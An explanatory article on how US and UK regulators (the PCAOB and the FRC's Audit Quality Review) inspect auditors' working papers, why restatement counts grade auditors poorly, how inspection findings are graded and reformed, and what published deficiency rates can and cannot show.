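# Inspecting auditors' working papers: what process review shows when outcomes are unknown

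## Why auditors are judged by their files

In an audit inspection, a public regulator examines a finished audit. Inspectors reopen the file the auditor compiled while checking a company's accounts and assess whether the recorded work supported the auditor's published opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the United Kingdom, the Audit Quality Review team (AQR) of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) carries out inspections. Neither body waits to find out whether the accounts were wrong, and in most cases no later event would show whether they were.

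### Audits, opinions and working papers

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which show what it earned over the year, what it owns and what it owes. Because managers have reasons to make the company look better than it is, an outsider audits the accounts to check them. In *Auditing and Its Regulators*, a briefing for the US Congress, Lyke (2003) explains that independent certified public accountants do this work under rules called generally accepted auditing standards. The SEC requires audited accounts when a company registers to sell new securities, and every year after that.

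An engagement is one audit of one client for one financial year. It ends in an audit opinion, the auditor's published statement on whether the accounts are fairly presented. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) says an audit should give "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, that the accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to a reader. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality* (2024) lists pensioners, employees and creditors among those readers, alongside investors. Hardly any of them can see the company's ledgers, and none of them sees the auditor at work. They see the opinion, and its standard wording is much the same whether the auditor did months of testing or almost none.

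The difference is in the working papers, also called the file. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, defines them as "the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions". They cover the planning, the procedures performed, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached, and they have to be specific. An auditor who tested a sample of sales invoices might record that the sample began at invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it, so that somebody else could pull the same invoices. The standard requires the file to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did, when, and with what result, and who reviewed the work.

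The file must also include evidence that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter and any disagreements within the team, even though the auditor might prefer to leave them out. The auditor must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing the report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, the auditor may add papers, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not remove any. A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement Regarding Audit Documentation* that without such documentation rules, inspectors could not tell whether firms were following the standards.

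### Why outcomes grade auditors badly

The obvious alternative is outcome review, which means waiting to see how often the accounts an auditor approved turn out to be wrong. The usual public sign of an error is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

Restatements are rare. Serious ones, known as "Big R" restatements, which companies must announce in a special filing with the SEC, ran at around 3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025). At that rate, a partner who signs ten opinions a year would meet one roughly every three years, and a partner who let through half as many errors would meet one every six or seven, so a whole career would hardly be long enough to tell the two apart. Counting every kind of restatement helps only a little. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* found 391 in 2025, down from 477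 the year before and the second-lowest total in twenty years. Restatements also come late. In an earlier edition of Ideagen's report, the average restatement covered 438 days, long enough for an error to pass through more than one annual audit.

Rare and late signals would still be usable if they revealed most of the errors. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, to estimate how many errors such signals reveal. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. All of them had to find a new auditor, and the new auditors, journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had strong reason to examine Andersen's former clients closely. Dyck and his co-authors counted only misconduct that had begun before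 the end of November 2001, so the sudden scrutiny cannot have deterred it.

If the same share *p* of companies was misreporting in both groups, and a fraction *d* of misreporting comes to light in normal times, then the observed rate among other auditors' clients is *p* × *d*. Among Andersen's former clients it is *p* × *D*, where *D* is the higher detection rate under scrutiny. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels *p* and leaves *d*/*D*, which is at least as large as *d* because *D* cannot exceed 1. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of misreporting that normally comes to light. For restatements it was 0.34. The best estimate across measures was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. On these figures, about two in three cases normally stay hidden, possibly more.

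The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other auditors' clients. If they were, some of the extra exposure reflected extra misconduct, and the ratio understates normal detection. Dyck and colleagues point to earlier studies that compared Andersen's clients with similar companies and found no more restatements among them. They also use "fraud" to mean alleged misconduct in which nobody proved intent, and their evidence comes from the years around 2001, before PCAOB inspections were routine. The exact fraction is therefore open to doubt, but even their highest figure, for cases in which the SEC took enforcement action, was 0.52, and a count that misses about half the errors is a poor basis for grading auditors.

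Which errors surface may also depend on who looks again. The PCAOB found that 29 per cent of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the year before it, compared with 11 per cent of companies generally. New auditors may be finding errors that the old ones missed, but a company's troubles may also cause it both to lose its auditor and to correct its accounts.

Even if every missed error came to light, restatements would still mislead, because their number also depends on how many errors clients make. Suppose two auditors have a hundred clients each. Auditor A's clients are well run, and only two put a serious error in their draft accounts. A catches one and misses the other. Auditor B's clients are messier, and twenty make serious errors, of which B catches seventeen and misses three. B ends up with three restatements to A's one, although B caught 85 per cent of the errors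 and A caught half. Ranking auditors by restatements would reward A and give B a reason to drop its difficult clients, who presumably need a good auditor most. Researchers have the same problem when they use restatements to measure audit quality. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* describes most public measures as a joint product of the company's reporting and the auditor's work.

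### Process review

Process review judges work by whether it was adequate when the auditor did it, and leaves aside whether the conclusion proved right. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* accordingly defines a good audit as one in which the auditor did enough work, by the relevant standards, to support the opinion. The two questions, about the work and about the accounts, can come apart:

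| | The accounts were right | The accounts were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The file is adequate** | The auditor traces a sample of sales to delivery notes and payments. The sales were real. | The auditor makes the same checks. The company and its customers had forged the papers together, and the forgeries were good. |
| **The file is inadequate** | The auditor accepts the managers' figure for warehouse stock without attending a count. The figure happens to be correct. | The auditor takes the same shortcut. A third of the stock does not exist. |

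Within each row the auditor did the same work and had different luck. Outcome review sorts audits by column, process review by row.

Outcome review misses the careless audit of clean accounts, at the bottom left, because nothing goes wrong, but an inspector can still criticise it. The PCAOB, for example, can record a deficiency even where the client's accounts are clean. Britain's first independent inspections found a milder problem. The FRC's *Report to the Secretary of State* of October 2005 said that auditors' key judgements appeared sound in the great majority of the engagements reviewed, but that in many of them the file contained too little evidence to show it, and inspectors had to rely on what the auditors told them. Such a gap may mean that the auditor skipped the work or only failed to record it. In the US, AS 1215 requires an auditor who discovers such a gap after the file has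 closed to show with persuasive other evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

The public and the profession tend to disagree about the top right cell. Shortly after the PCAOB's creation, the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported an "expectation gap" between what an audit is and what users expect of it, especially over the detection of fraud. A shareholder who has lost money will think an audit that missed a fraud has failed, while a process reviewer may conclude that the auditor did everything the standards required. That conclusion is only as good as the standards, and if well-made forgeries regularly get past auditors who follow them, the standards should be changed.

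The bottom right combines poor audit work with wrong accounts, and here reading the file can reveal the error. Gipper and colleagues recount that in the PCAOB's early inspections, inspectors found that five clients of Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, had misapplied a rule on which borrowings count as current liabilities (broadly, debts due within a year). Deloitte then searched its other audits and found the same error at three more companies.

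Inspectors usually cannot tell, though, whether the audited accounts are materially wrong. The PCAOB explains that its teams see only what the auditor retained and what the company has disclosed publicly, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. A deficiency therefore does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially wrong, except where the PCAOB has identified the audit opinion as incorrect. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023) gives the same caution about its worst grade. Firms can still be fined for poor work. The FRC's *Sanctions against Forvis Mazars LLP and Mr David Allen* (2026) announced a penalty of £577,125 for the firm, which had admitted serious breaches of auditing standards in three areas of its audit of Studio Retail Group, including the testing of expected credit losses. A later section examines the evidence on how closely poor files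 are associated with wrong accounts.

An AI evaluator, who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, faces the same difficulty after reporting that a model cannot, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack. Perhaps nobody skilled ever tries, or somebody succeeds and nobody traces the attack to the model. If harm does become public, it will reflect the attacker's skill and the developer's safeguards as well as the quality of the test. The report may also be correct even though the test was careless, because the model happens to be harmless.

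### From peer review to public inspection

The accounting profession reviewed auditors by their process before the PCAOB existed. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, set up a section for firms that audited listed companies and required its members to undergo peer review, in which other accountants examined each firm every three years. The Public Oversight Board, created the same year and funded by members' dues, oversaw the arrangement on the public's behalf. Its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) counted about 1,200 member firms, which together audited some 17,000 public companies.

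Peer reviewers read only a sample of working papers, mainly to judge a firm's quality control system, its own arrangements for producing adequate audits, and they gave one opinion on the whole firm. According to the sources that Gipper and colleagues collected, a firm could choose another firm as its reviewer, although the two could not review each other. James Doty, who chaired the PCAOB and so was not a neutral witness, wrote in 2011 that in twenty-five years the system had never issued an adverse or qualified report on a major firm. Other scholars in the same collection note that peer review had some force, because reviewers attached letters describing the weaknesses they found and administrators regularly ordered follow-up such as extra training. Peer reviewers were also practising auditors, whereas PCAOB inspectors are not allowed to practise, so the move to PCAOB inspection gave up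 some current expertise in return for independence.

Peer review broke down over auditors' independence from their clients. In May 2000 the AICPA's section refused to pay for special reviews, sought by the SEC, of whether the large firms were obeying the independence rules. In January 2002, after Enron failed, the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board. The board's members voted three days later to disband, and did so on 1 May. That month the GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) called peer review the keystone of a self-regulatory system that was fragmented and poorly coordinated, with a disciplinary arm widely seen as ineffective. The profession's investigators could not subpoena records or witnesses.

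Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. The Act created the PCAOB, which employs its own inspectors, is funded mostly by listed companies, and can punish auditors. Limited inspections of the four largest firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, began in June 2003, and full inspections followed in 2004. Inspectors still examined each firm's quality control, but they now also judged individual engagements separately.

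Britain made a similar change, though it had no scandal of Enron's size at home. Until then, the professional institutes had monitored their own member firms, which the FRC later called "essentially self-regulation". After Enron, a government review recommended in January 2003 that an independent unit inspect the audits that mattered most to the public. That unit, part of the FRC and a forerunner of today's AQR, began its first inspections in June 2004 (Accountancy Age, *Big Four audit inspections kick off*, 2004). It planned to be tougher on the major firms than its predecessors had been, and to challenge audit partners' judgements as well as their procedures. The professional bodies continued to monitor the other audits, and still monitor most smaller ones under the FRC's oversight.

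## How PCAOB and FRC inspectors review an audit file

Inspectors in both countries review a file after the auditor has closed it. In an invented example, a bank has lent $8 billion, mostly to homeowners and property companies. Its accounts include an allowance for loan losses (in British accounts, expected credit losses), which is the managers' estimate of how much the bank will never get back. Their model multiplies the chance that each kind of borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would then lose. This gives expected losses of 1.75 per cent of lending, or $140 million. The model does not include the recovery in property prices that the managers expect, so they deduct $20 million and report an allowance of $120 million.

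Nobody can check that figure the way they would check a cash balance, because most of the losses have not happened yet. Changing the loss rate by a tenth of a percentage point changes the allowance by $8 million, and the bank's auditor treats any error above $5 million as material.

According to the file, the audit team traced the loan balances to the bank's ledger and re-ran the model, and the firm's credit specialist made a separate estimate of the losses. The file contains the managers' own memo on the $20 million deduction and a one-line note that the team discussed the deduction with them and found it reasonable. A junior auditor also filed an outside forecast in which property prices keep falling.

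Inspectors often criticise audit work on loan losses. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists loan-loss allowances among the common findings. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review* of October 2025 summarises two years of inspections at the twelve largest firms. Expected credit losses accounted for 67 per cent of its key findings on provisions. The weaknesses included poor testing of data and of the adjustments that managers made after running their models.

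### What the file has to show

AS 1215 requires an audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor outside the team to understand, a test the PCAOB adapted from a US government auditing standard. Such an auditor has a reasonable understanding of audit work and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. For the bank, that means someone who, like a typical inspector, knows how banks estimate loan losses but has never met the team.

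The standard requires more extensive documentation where the auditor relied more on judgement, so an estimate needs more than, say, a count of cash. The file must link each risk the auditor identified to the work done in response. A summary called the engagement completion document must identify every significant finding or issue, which gives an inspector a place to start. The junior auditor's forecast has to stay in the file because it contradicts the conclusion on a significant matter. The file must also record what the team did about the forecast, and the bank's file has no such record.

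The seven-year retention period comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and AS 1215 counts it from the day the auditor releases the report. The PCAOB recently cut the deadline for completing the file from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). The change came in two stages, according to the current text of AS 1215. Firms that audited more than 100 issuers (companies with publicly sold securities) in 2024 had to comply for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and all other firms for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. A small firm whose client's year ends in December will therefore first have to meet the 14-day limit in early 2027, when it finishes the 2026 audit.

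The 14 days are only for assembling the file. The team must finish all its procedures, and its supervisors must finish their reviews, before the report is issued. A shorter window leaves less time to improve the record afterwards, which some auditors have done, as a later section describes, and lets inspectors open a final file a month sooner.

### Choosing the firms, the audits and the areas

The PCAOB inspects nearly 200 firms worldwide each year, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Stands Up Panel to Mold Firm Inspection Revamp* (2026). It inspects firms annually if they regularly audit more than 100 issuers, and at least every three years, with a few exceptions, if they audit 100 or fewer.

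Inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to review, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. They pick most audits because they think the accounts carry a heightened risk of material misstatement. They consider economic trends, developments in the industry, the company's size and changes in it, and the inspection history of the firm and the partner. If property prices were falling, for example, a bank with heavy property lending would be an obvious candidate. They pick the remaining audits at random so that firms don't know exactly what to expect, although auditors can still make good guesses. They usually choose from the firm's most recently completed audits.

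The team then chooses areas within each audit. In its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the PCAOB lists the criteria as complexity, significance, a heightened risk of misstatement, and a record of recurring deficiencies. The bank's loan-loss allowance would meet all of them. Its payroll probably would not, so the inspectors might never look at those papers. If an inspection finds nothing wrong, that finding therefore applies only to the areas the team read, and the PCAOB warns that its reports give no assurance about the rest.

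### From the file to the comment form

For each chosen area, inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. In the bank's case, they would ask how the team tested the $20 million deduction. Suppose the audit partner says the team compared the managers' view of property prices with two outside forecasts, but the file contains no such comparison. The inspectors raise a potential deficiency and discuss it with the firm, which may offer more documents. The firm finds a spreadsheet, dated three weeks before the opinion, that makes the comparison for house prices but not for commercial property. Under AS 1215, the spreadsheet can count as persuasive evidence of the house price comparison, but the partner's recollection can't count as evidence of the commercial property comparison because there is no written evidence for it to clarify.

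If inspectors still see a deficiency after this discussion, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The firm often makes its main argument in this reply. The bank's auditor might point out that its specialist separately estimated the losses at $115 million to $150 million, so the reported $120 million is within that range.

That is a reasonable defence, but the inspectors can test it. The range is $35 million wide, seven times the $5 million that the auditor itself called material, so it is weak evidence that the allowance is right to within that amount. The inspectors would also ask where the specialist's data came from. If the specialist used the bank's own risk grades for its borrowers, and nobody on the team tested those grades, any mistakes in them carry over into the estimate.

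### Sorting the findings

After the firm has replied, the PCAOB decides whether the matter belongs in the inspection report, and where. The categories depend on the kind of failing:

| Part of the report | What it contains | What could appear from the bank's audit | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | Deficiencies so significant that the firm, when it issued its opinion, lacked sufficient appropriate evidence to support it | Nobody tested the loan grades or the deduction for commercial property | Yes |
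| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | The auditor failed to tell the bank's audit committee something the standards require | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including those the firm reported itself | A member of the audit team owned shares in the bank | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | The firm's template for bank audits never asks staff to test managers' adjustments | Not at first |

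An audit of a large US company usually produces two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and a Part I.A deficiency can concern either. Suppose a committee of the bank's managers reviews the deduction every quarter, and the auditor relies on that review as a control. If the file contains only minutes showing that the committee met, the auditor has no evidence of what the committee examined or how closely. The PCAOB also commonly finds deficiencies involving controls of this type, in which a manager reviews someone else's figures.

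Part I.A concerns the evidence the auditor had on the day it signed. After receiving the comment form, the firm may go back to the bank, test the loan grades and conclude that the allowance was right. The accounts then stand, but the deficiency may still appear in the report. If the new work shows that the $20 million deduction had no basis, the firm may have to tell the bank's managers that the accounts need changing, and take steps to stop people relying on the old opinion.

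The published report identifies the bank only by a letter, such as "Issuer C", and its industry. The PCAOB omits the industry if it would identify the company. The PCAOB also says the report is not a balanced report card or a rating of the audit firm, and that a deficiency is not a finding of misconduct. If inspectors suspect misconduct, they can refer the matter to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or other authorities.

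### Quality control, confidentiality and the right to object

One bad file, such as the bank's, does not prove that the firm's system is bad, so inspectors examine the firm's quality control separately, though with less direct testing than they give to individual audits. They interview the firm's leaders, read a sample of partners' personnel files to see whether it rewards good auditing or winning clients, and check how it decides which clients to accept. Inspectors also look at the firm's internal inspections, and may compare its reviewers' results with their own findings on the same audit. If the firm's reviewers had passed the bank's file without comment, the PCAOB would have found a weakness in the firm's monitoring as well as in the audit. Inspectors then consider how serious and frequent the deficiencies are across the firm's audits, and whether they share a cause, such as the faulty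 template.

The resulting criticisms go into Part II, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps confidential for 12 months after the report. The Board can publish a criticism only if the firm fails to address it to the Board's satisfaction within that time. The threat of publication gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, but investors who rely on the firm's opinions in the meantime don't know about it.

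In practice the wait is longer than 12 months. PCAOB staff slides from 2026 use the example of accounts dated 31 December 2024. Inspectors review those audits between April and August 2025, and the inspection report is dated 31 March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to fix its quality control. The Board has historically taken between four months and three years after that to decide whether the firm succeeded. A criticism arising from the audit of the 2024 accounts could therefore stay hidden until 2030, even if the firm never resolved it. Staff have proposed a target of four to nine months for the decision. They also report that stakeholders asked what "to the satisfaction of the Board" means, and they plan to publish case studies and guidance on what counts as an adequate fix.

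A firm can contest findings by answering the comment form and, under the Act, by responding to a draft of the report. The Board attaches that response to the published version. If the firm still disagrees with certain findings, or with the Board's decision that the firm has not fixed its quality control, it has 30 calendar days to ask the SEC for a review. The Act also makes the documents that the Board prepares or receives in an inspection confidential and protects them from disclosure in civil lawsuits, so a shareholder suing the bank could not obtain the comment form from the PCAOB.

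The value of these rights depends on how firmly the regulator defends its inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, quotes a major law firm's view that there has "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. The post links this to cuts in the PCAOB's resources and a new, less assertive board, and expresses suspicion that inspectors are under pressure to go easy on the largest auditors. The law firm has an interest in encouraging challenges, so its remark is weak evidence that they are succeeding.

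### The same file at the FRC

The FRC's AQR team inspects the auditors of public interest entities, chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. It also covers some others, such as large companies on AIM, London's junior stock market. It inspects the larger audit firms every year and the rest generally every three years, though in some cases the interval can be as long as six. When choosing audits, it tries to cover the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, at regular intervals. It also considers each company's risk and the FRC's announced priority sectors.

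The review resembles the American one. AQR inspectors read selected areas of the file and assess whether the evidence was sufficient and the main judgements were appropriate. They discuss their concerns with the audit partner and senior team members. They do not use a checklist of requirements. Unlike the PCAOB, they also record good work. In its digest, the FRC praises audits of loan losses in which credit-modelling specialists recalculated the bank's model, and audits that tested managers' assumptions in detail and uncovered material errors. A good file for the invented bank would probably show that the specialist ran the model with an independent forecast of property prices.

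At the end of its review, the FRC gives the whole audit one of four grades, which depend on whether the findings are Key Findings or Other Findings. A Key Finding concerns the evidence, an important judgement or another important matter. An Other Finding is less serious but still calls for specific action in future audits.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Good | No findings that merit inclusion in the report |
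| 2. Limited improvements required | One or more Other Findings, however many, and no Key Findings |
| 3. Improvements required | One or more Key Findings that need more substantive improvements |
| 4. Significant improvements required | One or more Key Findings so serious that there is likely to be some doubt whether the opinion was appropriate |

A single Key Finding takes an audit to grade 3 or 4, whereas a dozen Other Findings leave it at 2. The bank's auditor failed to obtain enough evidence for a material estimate, which is a Key Finding, so the audit can get no better than a 3. Inspectors have to use judgement to choose between 3 and 4. The deduction was four times the material amount, and the team did nothing about a forecast that contradicted it. Inspectors could call this a lack of professional scepticism and grade the audit 4. A 3 would be easier to defend if the specialist's estimate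 had been based on properly tested data.

The PCAOB's categories do not correspond exactly to these grades. The PCAOB lists an audit in Part I.A if the evidence did not support the opinion, and it does not publicly rank the audits it lists there. An audit with a Key Finding but an adequately supported opinion could receive a grade 3 in Britain and stay out of Part I.A in the United States.

The two regulators also report their findings to different people. The FRC sends a confidential report on each audit to the firm and to the chair of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. The report covers what the inspectors reviewed, what they found and what the firm proposes to do, and the FRC offers the chair a follow-up call. The chair of the bank's audit committee would therefore learn directly that the auditor had not tested the $20 million, and could ask for better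 work or look for another auditor. Investors would not learn this, because individual inspection reports are confidential by law. The FRC does publish reports on the largest firms, as well as inspection findings with company names left out.

When an audit is graded 3 or 4, the FRC may require the firm to do more work or reassess its opinion. The FRC also considers further action and, where appropriate, assesses the case under its enforcement procedure. Only a small proportion of these audits lead to a formal investigation.

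### Putting the firm's system first

Inspection in both countries has centred on reading individual audit files, but the PCAOB now plans to change its approach. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (4 June 2026), its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, proposed making the firm's quality control system the primary focus and using individual audits to corroborate how the system works in practice. Logothetis, who spent more than four decades in the audit profession, argued that audit quality comes from systems rather than isolated engagements. He said that inspectors currently draw conclusions about a firm's whole system from a non-statistical sample of audits, with relatively little direct testing of the system.

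The speech relied on past failures. At Arthur Andersen, responsibility had become too widely spread for the centre to enforce the right accounting answer, even when people knew it. The audit firm for Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in 2002, had a system that flagged the engagement as risky and assigned a special review partner, but according to the SEC's allegations the review was not an effective control. Adelphia only partly supports the chairman's case, because the firm had the right safeguard on paper and an inspector would have had to look at the audit itself to find that it was failing. Logothetis accepts this, saying that the PCAOB will keep a baseline of traditional file reviews and may sometimes open more files than before.

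The change also has a precedent in the peer reviews that the PCAOB replaced, in which reviewers read working papers mainly to judge a firm's quality control. A public body with its own inspectors would now make that judgment, provided that it does not rely too heavily on the firms' own tests.

The new approach depends on QC 1000, a standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026. It requires a firm to identify the risks to the quality of its own audits, design responses to them and evaluate each year whether its quality control system works. A firm with many bank clients might identify the risk that its staff accept managers' adjustments too easily, and respond by requiring a credit specialist to test every adjustment above a certain size.

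The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and planned to apply it from December 2025, but postponed it for a year to give firms more time (PCAOB, 2025). In September 2026 it amended the standard to reduce costs (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026). Under one amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in an audit has to look for similar problems in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The failure in the bank's audit would still trigger a search, but many smaller failings would not.

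Another amendment removed the External QC Function, which would have required the largest firms to have an outsider review their evaluation of their own systems. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation* quotes a speaker at the Board's meeting who saw no "obvious case for rescission", least of all for firms that audit more than 500 issuers. The doubt seems fair, because an outside check on a firm's assessment of itself becomes more useful if inspectors are going to start from that assessment.

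The PCAOB set up an Inspections Modernization Council in May 2026 to help design the new inspections. Deloitte's *PCAOB Appoints Members of New Inspections Modernization Council* (2026) reports that the Board chose 12 members from more than 100 applicants. The council discussed the staff's slides in July and August. The PCAOB (2026) posted the slides on 24 August and stressed that the Board had authorised their release but had not approved their contents, so the details may change.

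Under the staff's proposal, inspectors would first assess each firm's risk from its clients, its partners' incentives and workloads, the results of its own monitoring, and outside signals such as restatements, lawsuits and short-sellers' reports. That assessment would determine how much they test. At a firm inspected every year, they would read 10 to 25 randomly chosen audits if the firm looked safe and 25 to 60 if it looked risky. At a firm inspected every three years, they would read 1 to 5 if it looked safe and 1 to 10 if it looked risky. They would always add some audits chosen for their risk and others chosen to test particular controls. Inspectors now choose most audits because they look risky, so a random sample would better represent a firm's ordinary work.

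For the invented bank's auditor, inspectors might begin with the rule that a specialist must test large adjustments. They would check a sample of bank audits to see whether specialists had done so, then read some of the files in full. If they found that auditors regularly ignored the rule, they would rate how much harm this could do and how likely it was to affect other audits. In the staff's example grid, high impact and moderate likelihood give a "high" rating, and anything rated moderate or above counts as a quality control deficiency.

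The staff would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a severity scale closer to the British grades. The worst category, "Audit Failure / Not Independent", would cover audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion and should do more work, or may not be independent. "Improvement Required" would cover significant deficiencies that are unlikely to affect the opinion, given other evidence in the file. The bank's audit would probably fall into the first category on its present file, but could have fallen into the second if someone had tested the loan grades. The reports would no longer include the less significant breaches now in Part I.B.

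Under the approach in the slides, inspectors could rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own testing of its controls and repeat some of it. The slides also include a question for the council about whether independent testing is necessary at all. The question matters because a firm that tests its controls badly may also report that they work well. Timing is also a problem because QC 1000 as amended lets each firm choose the date of its yearly evaluation. In the staff's example, a firm that picks 30 September would report too late for the current inspection, so inspectors could use the result only in the next one.

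On 19 November 2026 the Board approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). The Board had proposed modernising inspections, with a focus on quality control, as one of its goals.

The FRC likewise plans to put firms' systems of quality management first in 2026 and use file reviews to corroborate its findings about them. British firms have had longer to prepare because an international quality management standard, which also informed QC 1000, already applied to them. In its October 2025 digest, the FRC had asked firms to consider whether problems found in individual audits called for changes to their quality management systems.

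## What published inspection grades can show

The PCAOB and the FRC each publish the totals from their file reviews every year, and firms quote good totals as evidence of good auditing. But the totals also depend on which audits the inspectors chose, how much of each file they read and how strictly they graded, and any of these can change from year to year.

### The American and British series

The usual American measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The latest figures, which PCAOB staff published in October 2026, come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The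 Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% (later 38%) |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

In 2025, inspectors mostly reviewed audits of 2024 accounts. The all-firm figure for 2024 has two values because the staff first published an estimate, before all the firms' reports were final.

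The 2025 total covers parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. The Big Four account for 256 of those audits, about a third, but they audit about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. The rate for all the other firms is roughly 30 per cent. Weighting the two groups by market value instead of by number of inspections would lower the overall rate from 23 per cent to about 12, which is closer to the figure an investor in the whole market would want.

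In Britain, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the 116 audits inspected in 2025/26 needed no more than limited improvements, the top two of its four grades. The share was also 79 per cent the year before, when 120 audits were inspected, but over that year it fell from 86 to 83 per cent at the largest six firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) and rose from 38 to 46 per cent at all the other firms combined. In 2023/24, it was 74 per cent at the largest six and 21 per cent at the rest.

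The market-wide figure mostly reflects the six largest firms, which accounted for 103 of the 116 inspections. The 46 per cent for other firms is six audits out of 13, and one more good audit would have raised it to 54 per cent. Even at the Big Four, where the FRC inspected 19 or 20 audits per firm, one audit changes a firm's score by about five points. But all four scored at least 89 per cent for the second year running, while BDO stayed at 50 per cent. Across all firms, the number of audits in the worst grade fell from ten to three.

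In Britain 21 per cent of inspected audits fell short, and in America 23 per cent did. These figures do not show that the two countries' auditors are about equally good, because the regulators use different thresholds and the American total includes far more small firms. Even within Britain, the results depend heavily on who does the inspecting and which audits they inspect. At firms outside the largest six, the professional bodies gave good marks to 92 per cent of the audits they inspected, while the FRC gave them to 46 per cent of those it inspected. The FRC suggests that part of the gap reflects the size and complexity of the audits it covers.

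### PwC's six audits out of 64

A single firm's deficiency rate is based on a small number of audits. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of PwC's audits in 2025 and found Part I.A deficiencies in six, a rate of 9.4 per cent.

Suppose for the moment that the PCAOB had drawn those 64 at random from all of PwC's audits of listed companies, and that inspectors would have faulted a share *p* of the whole population. Different samples of 64 would give different rates, scattered around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/64). About 95 per cent of samples would land within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. The 95 per cent interval therefore consists of every value of *p* that satisfies

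|6/64 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/64)

Solving for the two end points gives about 4 per cent and 19 per cent. If the true rate were 19 per cent, the standard deviation would be 4.9 percentage points, so a sample rate of 9.4 per cent would be unusually low but just about believable.

The interval includes PwC's result for 2024, when inspectors faulted ten of 64 audits, or 16 per cent, so PwC's improvement could easily be luck. Across the Big Four, inspectors faulted 20 of 256 audits in 2025. This larger sample gives a narrower interval of roughly 5 to 12 per cent, well below the 20 per cent faulted in 2024.

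This arithmetic accounts only for sampling error, and the PCAOB did not draw a random sample of PwC's audits. In each year from 2022 to 2024, at the firms it inspects annually, it chose about three-quarters of the audits for their risk and only 16 to 21 per cent at random. A specialist team looking at particular topics chose the rest. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would be no more representative.

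### Why the inspected audits do not stand for the rest

Audits selected for risk sometimes do worse than those selected at random, and the published rate then overstates the problem. The PCAOB staff expected about 37 per cent of the risk-based selections in 2024 to end up in Part I.A, compared with 19 per cent of the random ones. But in 2023 the two groups were almost level, at 40 and 39 per cent. So no fixed correction would turn the published rate into a rate for all audits.

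The size of the apparent improvement also depends on how the audits were selected. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate for random selections halved, while the rate for risky ones fell by only three points. The random group is the better guide to ordinary audits, but it is much smaller, so chance affects its rate more.

The FRC tried something similar in 2025/26, adding a sample of lower-risk audits at the largest six firms. It found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk audits. This is some evidence that its results don't apply only to high-risk audits, although with 103 audits across both groups, the comparison could have missed a real gap of several points.

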